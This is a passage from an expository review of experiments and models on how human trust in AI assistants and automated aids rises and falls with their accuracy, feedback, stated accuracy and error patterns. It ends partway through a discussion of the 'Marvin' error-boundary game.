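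People may take repetition as evidence. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said they had become more confident because ChatGPT gave the same answer several times. In the Nobel experiment, 15 of the 16 people who had started with the right answer gave it up after reading two or three passages that agreed on the wrong one. But all three people who read only one wrong passage also gave up their right answer. Because one confident answer was already so persuasive, the experiment could show little about whether repeating it had any further effect.

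In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with a language model. Depending on the condition, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers told only some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

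Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Participants had not learned to tell the two apart after five conversations. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%.

Like the forecast that is always 5 degrees too high, an assistant that is always wrong about two-option questions is useful to anyone who spots the pattern, because they can choose the other option and be right every time. An assistant that is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss. Yet in the first experiment, where all 123 participants received feedback, the always-wrong assistant was not significantly less persuasive than the half-right one. Random guessing would produce four wrong answers in a row one time in sixteen, so participants had some reason to be unsure that the pattern would continue.

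## A memory-test aid: how each right or wrong answer moves trust

Feedback helped people resist the assistant that was always wrong, but five conversations are too few to measure how much each mistake contributed. Researchers need a task with many quick answers and a trust rating after each one. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) used a memory test for this.

Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended the left or the right picture, and they made a final choice. The screen showed whether this choice was correct, which also revealed whether the aid had been right. They ended each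 trial by rating their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many.

The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of trial.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
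| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

People hardly ever dropped an answer that the aid had agreed with, so there were too few of those trials to analyse.

Wrong advice lowered trust much more than right advice raised it. When the participant's own two choices were the same, trust fell about three times as many points after a mistake by the aid as it rose after a correct answer. Earlier experiments had found a similar imbalance, but their participants saw only one or two failures, which might have stood out because they were rare. Here, the 70% aid made 12 mistakes in 40 trials, so its failures were not rare.

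### Equal errors that count unequally

People show outcome bias when they judge a decision by its result, even though luck or someone else's choices affected that result. Some participants first chose the right picture and then got wrong advice from the aid. Their trust in it fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer but by only 3.7 if they kept the right one, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases.

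There was no clear outcome bias when the advice was right, since the difference between 1.9 and 1.6 was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit when it helps them avoid a mistake.

The contrast effect is the tendency to judge something by comparison with what is next to it, here the participant's own first choice. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points if the participant had been wrong and by 1.2 if they had already been right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they had been right and by 4.2 if they had also been wrong, although the difference between these two drops was only marginally significant.

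This is a problem for the formula, because someone with a good memory would gain less trust from the same correct advice than someone with a poor one. It also complicates Lee and Moray's method of subtracting self-confidence from trust. Yang and colleagues argue that the two aren't independent, because people's ability affects both their self-confidence and how their trust changes.

The evidence for outcome bias is weaker than it looks, because participants chose whether to follow the wrong advice. They were probably more likely to follow it when they already trusted the aid, and so had more trust to lose. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows how much this kind of self-selection can matter. After an AI made what they would have seen as an obvious mistake, participants changed their estimates in response to its next recommendation 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most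 of that gap arose because the people who saw such mistakes rarely changed their estimates anyway. With controls for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank from about 11 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer significant, though people still moved their estimates very slightly less towards the advice after such a mistake.

### Why fixed steps fail

The simplest way to turn these results into a model is to assume that every right answer adds a fixed number of points and every wrong answer subtracts a fixed number. As an illustration, take the plain averages of the three rows for right advice and the three for wrong advice, which are +1.57 and −4.3. Trust then breaks even at the accuracy p for which

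1.57p = 4.3(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.73. Trust would keep falling in an aid that is right less than 73% of the time, and keep rising in one that is right more often.

Suppose everyone starts at 70, close to participants' average score on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust machines. There are 39 steps between the 40 ratings.

| Aid's accuracy | Average step | Predicted final trust | Observed final trust |
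|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.19 | 62 | 56.6 |
| 80% | +0.39 | 85 | 73.8 |
| 90% | +0.98 | 108 | 81.6 |

The model predicts a trust rating of 108 out of 100, which is impossible. Changing the starting point wouldn't fix this model, because it predicts a gap of 46 points between the best and worst aids wherever people start, and the observed gap was 25. The amount by which each answer moves trust must therefore get smaller somewhere. Lee and Moray's time-series equation has a milder form of the same problem, since its predicted trust can settle above the top of the scale.

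Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in step size between the three aids. They conclude that less accurate aids end up with less trust simply because they make more mistakes. That would explain the order of the groups, which was the same on two questionnaires given at the end. But identical steps would have spread the groups further apart. With 75 people divided among three aids, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in step size.

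Along with the aid's accuracy, people's general willingness to trust machines predicted their final trust in it. For a given aid, someone who scored 10 points higher on general willingness finished with about 4.5 points more trust, even after 40 trials.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model whose steps shrink automatically. It describes a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. One can think of α as the person's accumulated evidence in favour of the system and β as the evidence against it. Predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

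trust = α / (α + β)

The update rule is very simple:

- After a success, add s to α and leave β alone.
- After a failure, add f to β and leave α alone.

The weights s and f differ from person to person, and so do the starting values of α and β.

Suppose s = 1, f = 3, and someone starts with α = 14 and β = 6, which gives a trust of 0.70. A right first answer raises trust to 15/21, or 0.71, and a wrong one lowers it to 14/23, or 0.61. After 100 answers, 80 of them right, α is 94, β is 66 and trust is 0.59. One more wrong answer then lowers trust by about one percentage point, compared with nine for a wrong first answer. Later answers change trust less because every answer adds to the denominator.

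The same rule determines where trust ends up. After n answers from a system with accuracy p, there have been about pn successes and (1 − p)n failures, so α has grown by pns and β by (1 − p)nf. When n is large, these amounts swamp the starting values. The n's then cancel, and trust settles at

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

If failures weigh three times as much as successes, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. At 80% accuracy it settles at 0.57, and at 70% it settles at 0.44. If the two weights are equal, trust settles at the system's accuracy. So if trust on this scale is read as the expected share of right answers, a person who gives failures extra weight will keep undertrusting the system however much experience they get.

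This is a precise form of the formula for trust, with two changes. First, the ratio of f to s varies from person to person, so two users who have seen exactly the same answers can settle at different levels of trust. Second, the model leaves out consistency, because it records each answer only as right or wrong. It makes no difference whether errors are all the same size, whether the system contradicts itself, or whether its mistakes all occur in one kind of case.

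Under the model, the three-to-one steps in the memory experiment are also compatible with equal weights for successes and failures. With α = 15, β = 5 and both weights equal to 1, trust starts at 0.75. A success raises it by 1.2 points out of 100 and a failure lowers it by 3.6, very close to what Yang and colleagues observed when participants were right both times. Failures have more effect here only because trust is already high and has further to fall than to rise.

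The final ratings are better evidence that failures weigh more than successes. With equal weights, trust should have approached 70, 80 and 90, but it ended between 6 and 13 points lower. Weighting failures about 1.7 times as heavily as successes would give 58, 70 and 84, within four points of the observed averages. This ratio was chosen to fit just three numbers. The estimate also depends on trust having settled by the fortieth trial, and on people using the rating line as a scale of accuracy, which they had not been asked to do.

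### What the tally forgets

In the Beta model, the order of errors does not affect the final level of trust. Ten failures followed by ninety successes produce the same level as ninety successes followed by ten failures. This conflicts with the evidence in Lee and See's review that a bad start does lasting damage to trust, and with Lee and Moray's equation, in which recent faults matter most.

The growing tally also makes trust in the model slow to adjust when a system's accuracy changes. Suppose the person with α = 14, β = 6 and failures weighing three times as much sees 100 answers from a system that is right 90% of the time. Their trust is then 0.74. If an update lowers the accuracy to 70%, their trust after another 100 answers is still 0.58, while a newcomer with the same starting trust who has seen only 100 answers from the worse version is at 0.47. Guo and Yang assume that the system's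 ability stays constant, so their model isn't meant for this case, but people who use regularly updated software are in it most of the time.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each steered four simulated drones and checked their camera images for threats, with help from a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang started with parameters typical of the other 38 people, then adjusted them using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The fitted f was larger than s for most people, and α usually started higher than β, meaning people began with a favourable view.

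The model's typical prediction error (root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation. The model's error fell to 0.059 when it received a rating every second trial, and rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials. These errors are small, but trust changes slowly in such tasks, so it would have been useful to compare the model with simply assuming that each person's trust had stayed at the last reported value.

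The average also hides people the model fits badly. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust follows the model, "oscillators", whose trust swings up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stays low. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues found the same types in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), and reported that disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable, and expected less of the robot. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), 91 people were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators, and all three types appeared at every level of reliability.

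The labels have limited meaning because the sorting uses the model's own prediction error, so an oscillator is more or less by definition someone the model predicts badly. Still, about 30% of people in the 2024 study fell outside the group whose trust the model describes well. The system's accuracy seems to have little effect on a disbeliever's trust.

### Inferring trust from what people do

Asking for a rating every few seconds is impractical when someone is supervising a real robot. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes a model called OPTIMo that learns from the person's actions as well as their ratings. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, which treats trust as a hidden quantity and revises the probability of each possible level as evidence comes in.

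Xu had 21 robotics researchers supervise a simulated drone that tried to follow roads and coastlines. They could take over the steering at any time and press buttons to report that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They also rated their trust after each session of about a minute. OPTIMo works in steps of three seconds:

1. It predicts the new level of trust from the previous level, the robot's current performance and any change in that performance.
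2. It checks each possible level against what the person did. If they took over the steering, low or falling trust becomes more probable, unless they were only switching the drone to a new target.
3. It uses button presses and ratings in the same way whenever there are any.

For one participant, the fitted model raised predicted trust by 0.64 points out of 100 for every three seconds of good work. It subtracted 1.18 points when the robot first failed and 0.89 for each further step until it recovered. These changes are again fixed in size, and OPTIMo stays within the scale only because it cuts off the probabilities at 0 and 100. Using its predictions alone, it would raise this person's predicted trust from the middle of the scale to nearly complete trust in about four minutes of faultless driving.

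Evidence from people's actions can correct such predictions. In Xu's data, trust ratings were strongly related to how often someone took over and only weakly to how often the robot failed. But the robot counted a failure only when it couldn't find any boundary to follow, so the count would leave out errors the user could see, such as following the wrong road.

Whether OPTIMo predicts trust better than other models depends on what information it gets. Guo and Yang found it the least accurate of the three models they compared, with an error of 0.139, but their data contained no takeovers, so they used a version that relied only on the robot's performance history. Xu fitted the full model to each person's first five sessions and predicted their ratings after the last five. The error was 0.16 with three-second time steps and 0.12 with time steps as long as a session. A version of Lee and Moray's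 equation fitted to each person had an error of 0.32, but one fitted to all participants together, with an extra measure of performance, had an error of 0.14. With only five ratings per person to predict, OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for a third of the participants.

Later researchers have kept the idea of a hidden trust state. The model in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates the probability that a person's trust is high. When the researchers averaged over sets of three trials, its estimates followed the median of participants' ratings, which is easier than following each individual's. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) switches between several linear equations, so that trust can respond more strongly to bad performance than to good. It also lets the update rule vary from person to person,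 on the grounds that experience, background and personality affect how trust changes.

### Whether people update like the tally, and whether failures always weigh more

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested the Beta rule itself on 240 people. Participants estimated the assistant's chance of being right, which is narrower than trust but has a correct answer. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures, and each person saw ten answers per task.

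Before each task, participants said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. The researchers used this to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief, and so how far Bayes' rule would move it after each answer. This calculation is the Beta tally with both weights equal to one. People's beliefs moved in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but only about half as far.

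Their starting beliefs also depended on the previous task. Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same and its performance on one task could be some evidence about another. In the Beta model, starting values stop mattering in the long run, but ten answers are too few for that, and people often try a new feature fewer than ten times before deciding whether to use it.

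The extra weight of failures also depends on what the system has led people to expect. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then learned whether they had judged correctly. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the stated confidence could help them.

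The AI was right half the time in every condition, but one version was overconfident and another underconfident. Li and Steyvers fitted a model with separate learning rates for right and wrong answers. Each rate multiplies the gap between what a person expected and what happened, so the size of that gap alone can't explain a difference between the rates. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust (the tendency to believe the AI regardless of its stated confidence) was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after successes. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes.

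Successes therefore affected trust more than failures did when the AI was underconfident. Li and Steyvers attribute this to people learning most from the most informative answers, such as a confident mistake by an overconfident AI or a hesitant success by an underconfident one. Over 50 trials, baseline trust fell for the overconfident AI and rose for the underconfident one, although both were equally accurate.

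## Stated and observed accuracy of a classifier: whether users respond to the true rate

Li and Steyvers's participants had to work out how good the AI was from its answers. People who use a classifier at work have often heard an accuracy figure first, such as a vendor's claim of 90%. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether such a figure affects trust, and whether it still does once people have seen how the model performs.

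Participants predicted whether a person on each of 40 real speed dates wanted to see their date again. They first read about the person, including how that person had rated their date's attractiveness, sincerity and other qualities. After making each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. They got no feedback on individual dates, but after the first 20, a screen showed what percentage they and the model had each got right.

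In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had made correct predictions for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the daters in a large data set. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that had these accuracies on 500 other daters but made identical predictions for the dates in the experiment. Everyone therefore saw the same advice, which was right on 16 of the first 20 dates.

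Yin and colleagues measured how often people's final answers agreed with the model, how often people who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer, and how much people said they trusted the model on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives eta squared, the share of the variation in each measure that the stated accuracy explains.

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
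| Agreement | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects are statistically significant but small. Before the feedback, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who had been told 60%, 70% or nothing. A ten-cent bonus for each right answer made no detectable difference. The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the behaviour, because people rated both halves at the end of the session, when the feedback could have affected their memory of the first half.

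### Three accuracies

The formula for trust has one term for accuracy, but this experiment involves true, stated and observed accuracy. True accuracy is how often the model would be right over all the cases its user will ever face. Nobody knows it, so users have to rely on the other two. Stated accuracy comes from a test on other cases and will mislead users if their own cases are different. Observed accuracy comes from the user's own cases, but usually very few of them.

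Stated and observed accuracy can have very different margins of error. A stated accuracy of 90%, measured on 500 test cases, has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the user's cases are of the same kind. An observed score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 56% to 94%.

Someone who thought the test cases and the speed dates were alike should pool them. The model with a stated accuracy of 90% would have 450 + 16 right answers out of 520, or 89.6%, and the one with a stated accuracy of 60% would have 300 + 16, or 60.8%. Participants should therefore still have trusted the two models very differently after the feedback, but the variation in trust that stated accuracy explained fell by about three quarters or more. Although participants knew only that the test set was large, the 20 dates still seem to have had far too much influence on them.

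That judgement depends on the cases in use being like those in the test data. Models often do worse in use than in testing because the cases differ, and a user who suspects this is right to give their own experience a lot of weight. Yin and colleagues think that doing so is probably desirable in such settings, but they also warn that a good model may lose its users' trust if it happens to make mistakes early on.

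Two further experiments varied what people observed. In one, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model then got 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. Stated accuracy affected trust after a perfect record, but had no detectable effect after a record of 55%. In the other, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90% and the observed accuracy was 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone saw the same predictions in the second half, so any differences in that half had to come from what people had heard or seen earlier. Observed accuracy affected agreement, switching and reported trust at both stated levels. Stated accuracy also had an effect, even after a record of 55%, unlike in the first experiment, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

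*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) later examined the model's confidence in each prediction alongside its stated and observed accuracy. Both kinds of accuracy generally affected trust more than confidence did, especially once people had seen the model perform.

### The user's own score

In the first speed-dating experiment, people in all ten groups followed the model more after the feedback, including the groups that had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it achieve 80%. If they had been comparing the model's record with its stated accuracy, those groups should have followed it less.

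Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. The clearest evidence comes from people whose own score fell between the stated and the observed accuracy. For example, someone might have heard 60%, scored 70% and then learned that the model had scored 80%. If such people judged the stated figure against their own score, they should have trusted the model less. But those who had heard 60% switched to its answers 11 to 15 percentage points more often.

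This analysis was exploratory, and every group got feedback, so some of the increase could be due to people tiring of the task and leaving more of it to the model. The increase was also not significant among people who were told the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and scored below 55% themselves. A large enough gap between stated and observed accuracy seems to cancel the effect of people seeing that the model did better than they did.

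Lee and Moray's operators made a similar comparison. If people decide this way, the formula should include the user's accuracy as well as the system's.

### Aversion and appreciation

These results seem to conflict with a well-known finding. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore reported nearly the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants relied more on advice about song popularity, romantic matches and other questions when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

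Aversion and appreciation conflict less than their names suggest, because aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas appreciation is mostly about what people expect of algorithms beforehand. Responses also depend on the alternative to the algorithm and on the subject. Yin and colleagues note that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's prediction and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. Yeomans and colleagues found that people distrusted a system that recommended jokes, although it predicted what others would find funny better than humans did.

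On this account, the speed-dating participants should have been averse to the classifier, because they had seen evidence of its errors and could fall back on their own judgement. But they saw only its total, next to their own lower total, and never had to watch it make a particular mistake.

How people deal with each mistake does seem to affect their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. The system made 18 mistakes in every condition. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong. Others also corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from the corrections.

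Participants who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than those who did not. Whether participants corrected the boxes explained 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust. This held whether accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the session, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Participants noticed these changes, but they had no detectable effect on trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable. Fixing errors is also more work, which people may have resented.

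Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This proposed remedy may not increase trust, though, because willingness to use a system isn't the same as trust in it. Someone may prefer a system they can correct because they don't trust it to be right on its own.

### How well people perceive the rate

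For observed accuracy to affect trust, users must be able to judge it from experience. In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (2019), Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues asked 30 people to play quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. The inspectors couldn't see the glasses, only a warning light that was right between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on the system. After passing each glass or setting it aside for examination, they learned its real condition, estimated the system's accuracy so far and rated their trust in it. Each person completed 30 trials with each of seven systems.

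After five trials, people's average estimates differed between systems, and after about 25 they had stopped changing. The final estimates were close to the truth for systems that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. For systems at 50% and below, the estimates were off by more than 10 points but still in the right order. Trust rose when a system was right more than 70% of the time and fell when it was less accurate. In an earlier experiment with 21 people, Yu, Conway and colleagues put the turning point between 70% and 80% (*User Trust Dynamics*, 2017).

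In the earlier experiment, the correlation between the systems' accuracy and people's final trust in them was 0.9996. It was calculated from just four accuracies and four average ratings, so it is weak evidence that the simple formula holds for individuals. The researchers had also rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest became 0 and their highest became 1. Someone whose ratings ranged only from 6 to 7 would then have the same range as someone who had used the whole scale. Rescaling therefore removes many of the differences between people that would contradict the formula.

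People's decisions followed their perceptions less closely. In the 2019 experiment, Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line:

share of decisions that follow the system = 0.52 + 0.47 × perceived accuracy

The line explains 65% of the variation, apparently in the averages for each level of perceived accuracy rather than in individual decisions. It predicts that people who think a system is right 70% of the time will follow it 85% of the time. But these inspectors had no other information, so they should have followed such a system every time. Someone who departs from it at random on 15% of trials will be right only 64% of the time, instead of 70%.

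The line predicts that people who thought a system was right 30% of the time would still follow it on about two thirds of trials, even though doing the opposite would have made them right 70% of the time. People were probably experimenting in some of these trials, since they followed distrusted systems less in later ones.

### Accuracy against explanations

The inspectors saw the true answer after every trial, but participants in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) could judge the answers for themselves. They classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets with a classifier's labels. The classifier's accuracy was 97%, 76% or 3%. Different versions highlighted the words that had most influenced the label, random words, or nothing. The table shows average trust scores, out of 5, from 286 valid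 questionnaire responses.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects trust more than explanations do. Their full results support this, since trust differed by up to a full point between classifiers and by at most 0.4 points between explanation conditions. But the comparison depends heavily on a classifier that was almost always wrong, which no company would sell. Without explanations, raising accuracy from 76% to 97% increased trust by 0.4 points, and random highlighting lowered trust in the 76% classifier by the same amount. None of the explanations raised reported trust in any classifier.

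The 3% classifier always gave the opposite label to the 97% classifier, so it was just as predictable. But without explanations, participants rated its predictability at 2.1 and that of the accurate classifier at 3.2. People seem to interpret a question about predictability partly as a question about accuracy, which is another reason to be careful with ratings that supposedly separate consistency from accuracy.

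In the questionnaire, people reported more trust in the 97% classifier when it gave no explanation than when it highlighted influential words. But when it was wrong, they adopted its label 36% of the time with highlighting and 6% of the time without an explanation. These percentages are based on very few decisions, because the classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets.

### Snow days

Weather forecasts are a harder case for the formula because people have years of experience with them. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked students to decide whether a school should close for snow, which it was supposed to do if at least six inches fell. An invented forecasting service predicted the snowfall, and following it led to the right decision 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each participant made ten decisions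 with only the forecast and ten with the forecast plus weather data such as temperature and humidity. The two experiments had 208 and 163 participants.

Reported trust was high at both levels of reliability. In the first experiment, people rated their trust in each forecast before deciding, and their ratings of the more and less reliable services differed by an estimated 0.01 points on a six-point scale. Adding the weather data raised these ratings by 0.39 points, although it did not make the forecasts more accurate or indicate which ones were wrong. More than half of the participants thought the service with the data was more accurate.

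Participants did trust the more reliable service more when they rated each service after all ten forecasts, by 0.35 points in the first experiment and 0.84 points in the second. Ratings of individual forecasts would be slower to show a difference because some were made before participants had seen many errors.

People did notice the errors. In the first experiment, those with the 70% service estimated on average that it was wrong 32% of the time, and those with the 90% service estimated 16%. They perceived most of the 20-point gap but followed the 90% service only slightly more often, about 90% of the time compared with about 85% for the 70% service. As with the warning light, someone with no better evidence does best to follow the 70% service every time, although Short considers even 85% too often.

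People's behaviour did change with how close a forecast was to the six-inch threshold. A two-inch error could change the decision if the forecast was six inches, but not if it was nine. This distance explained 31% of the variation in whether people followed the forecast in the first experiment and 42% in the second. Reliability and the weather data together explained only 4% and 9%. People were right to use the distance, because all the errors that mattered occurred within two inches of the threshold. They were judging each forecast by how likely it was to lead to the wrong decision, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

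### When nobody reveals the right answer

Users of medical AI may not learn for months, if ever, whether a prediction was right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions about skin lesions. Each prediction came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be a melanoma, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the model. Each participant read one of five introductions to the system and then saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how accurate the model was. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

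Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust in individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in their overall trust in the system, as measured by a questionnaire. An introduction that showed how small changes to an image could change the prediction had some effect on ratings of individual predictions. Whether people saw good or bad examples beforehand made no detectable difference.

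Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust in individual predictions and the model's actual performance. They interpret this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality. But the model's performance differed between sets, so the gaps would have differed even if everyone had given every prediction the same rating. The 6.4% is a better guide to how much people responded to the cases they saw, though they may have been responding to the scores and maps, which also differed, rather than to accuracy.

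### What performance leaves unexplained

Hoff and Bashir (2015) offer a way to sort the other influences. As Yu and colleagues summarise their account, trust has three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which depends on culture, demographics and personality.
- Situational trust depends on the task, the type of system, workload, perceived risks and even mood.
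- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it, such as reputation, exists before the person uses the system, and the rest develops with use.

Accuracy mainly affects learned trust. Stated accuracy does so before use and observed accuracy during use. The students' confidence in an invented weather service probably came from real forecasts, which they said they trusted "quite a bit". In the skin-lesion study, one of the most consistent predictors of trust in the system was a general tendency to trust, which is part of dispositional trust.

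Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that a system's performance affects trust but is not the only influence. Hancock and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that the robot's characteristics, especially its performance, contributed most to trust. Across all the factors they studied, the average experimental effect was 0.71 standard deviations, and the average correlation was 0.26, which corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in trust. Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 65 articles and found that characteristics of the user, the AI and the context all predicted trust.

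Short cites two newer studies. Patton and Wickens (2024) found that greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised people's use of the system. Sargent and colleagues (2023) found that showing people more about how a system works raised trust, with an effect size of 0.81. Under the formula, such information shouldn't affect trust if accuracy stays fixed. But the information also reduced errors, with an effect size of 0.99, so some of the extra trust may have come from better results.

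How much of the variation in trust a system's accuracy explains depends largely on how much accuracy varies. In the tweet experiment, assuming groups of equal size, the classifier's accuracy explains roughly 40% of the variation in trust among people who saw no explanations. Without the classifier that was almost always wrong, the figure falls to about 14%. In the snow experiments, where the services were right 70% or 90% of the time, reliability and the weather data together explained 6% and 12% of the variation in final trust. Lasting differences between participants explained about another third. The accuracy of two real products will usually differ by an amount closer to the 20-point gap between the forecasting services than to the gap between 3% and 97% in the tweet experiment.

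## An assistant named Marvin: knowing where a system fails, and what updates change

Short's students could tell from how close a snow forecast was to six inches whether it might mislead them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this kind of knowledge with a game in which only that knowledge helps players.

Players decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. The objects differ in features such as shape, size and colour, and an assistant called Marvin suggests a label for each. The player can accept the label or press a button that computes the right one. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 if Marvin is wrong, while computing earns nothing. Players can't learn to spot defects themselves, because the researchers generated the rule for defects at random. They do see the result of each choice, and they can score well only by learning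 when Marvin is wrong.

Marvin is right 80% of the time. Over 100 objects, a player who always accepts its labels gains 4 cents on each of 80 objects and loses 16 cents on each of the other 20, breaking even on average. A player who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong accepts only the other 80 labels and earns $3.20.

If p is the chance that a particular label is right, accepting it pays only when

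4p − 16(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 0.8. Marvin's overall accuracy is exactly at the break-even point. Someone who accepts half the labels at random will average zero, and so will someone who accepts 90% of them at random. No general level of trust in Marvin is better than any other, and a player can earn money only by treating some objects differently from others.

### Simple boundaries and clean ones

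A player must learn Marvin's error boundary to know which labels to accept. Bansal and colleagues describe this boundary in logical terms. A literal is a single condition, such as "small", and a conjunction joins literals with "and". If a medical classifier errs on old patients with high blood pressure and on young patients with low blood pressure, its error boundary has two conjunctions of two literals each.

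A boundary is parsimonious if it has a simple description, and stochastic to the extent that the description fails to separate errors from successes. If the classifier errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, its boundary isn't stochastic. If it gets 10% of those patients right, the boundary is slightly stochastic.

Even a simple, clean boundary takes time to learn. In one version of the game, Marvin mislabelled every small circle and nothing else. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes how one player learned this over 100 rounds. The player lost money on a small red circle and learned to compute for small red circles. Small blue circles then surprised the player and caused several more losses. After one last mistake with a red one, the player worked out that colour didn't matter and made no more errors.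 Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

Players scored higher when one conjunction described Marvin's errors than when it took two. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose from two to seven. Adding literals to a single conjunction raised scores, even though the researchers define a boundary with more literals as less parsimonious. They attribute the higher scores to the errors becoming more specific.

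That explanation can also account for the effect of extra features. Suppose every feature has two possible values. With three features, "small circle" covers two kinds of object, red and blue, while "small red circle" covers only one. With seven features, a two-literal boundary such as "small circle" covers 32 kinds. A player who remembers particular failures, as the one with the circles did at first, has far more to remember. For such players, the number of different-looking failures may matter more than the length of the description.

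The researchers varied stochasticity by changing how often Marvin erred on objects that fitted the description and on objects that didn't. The table gives the most a player who knew the description could expect to earn, assuming Marvin's overall accuracy stayed at 80%.

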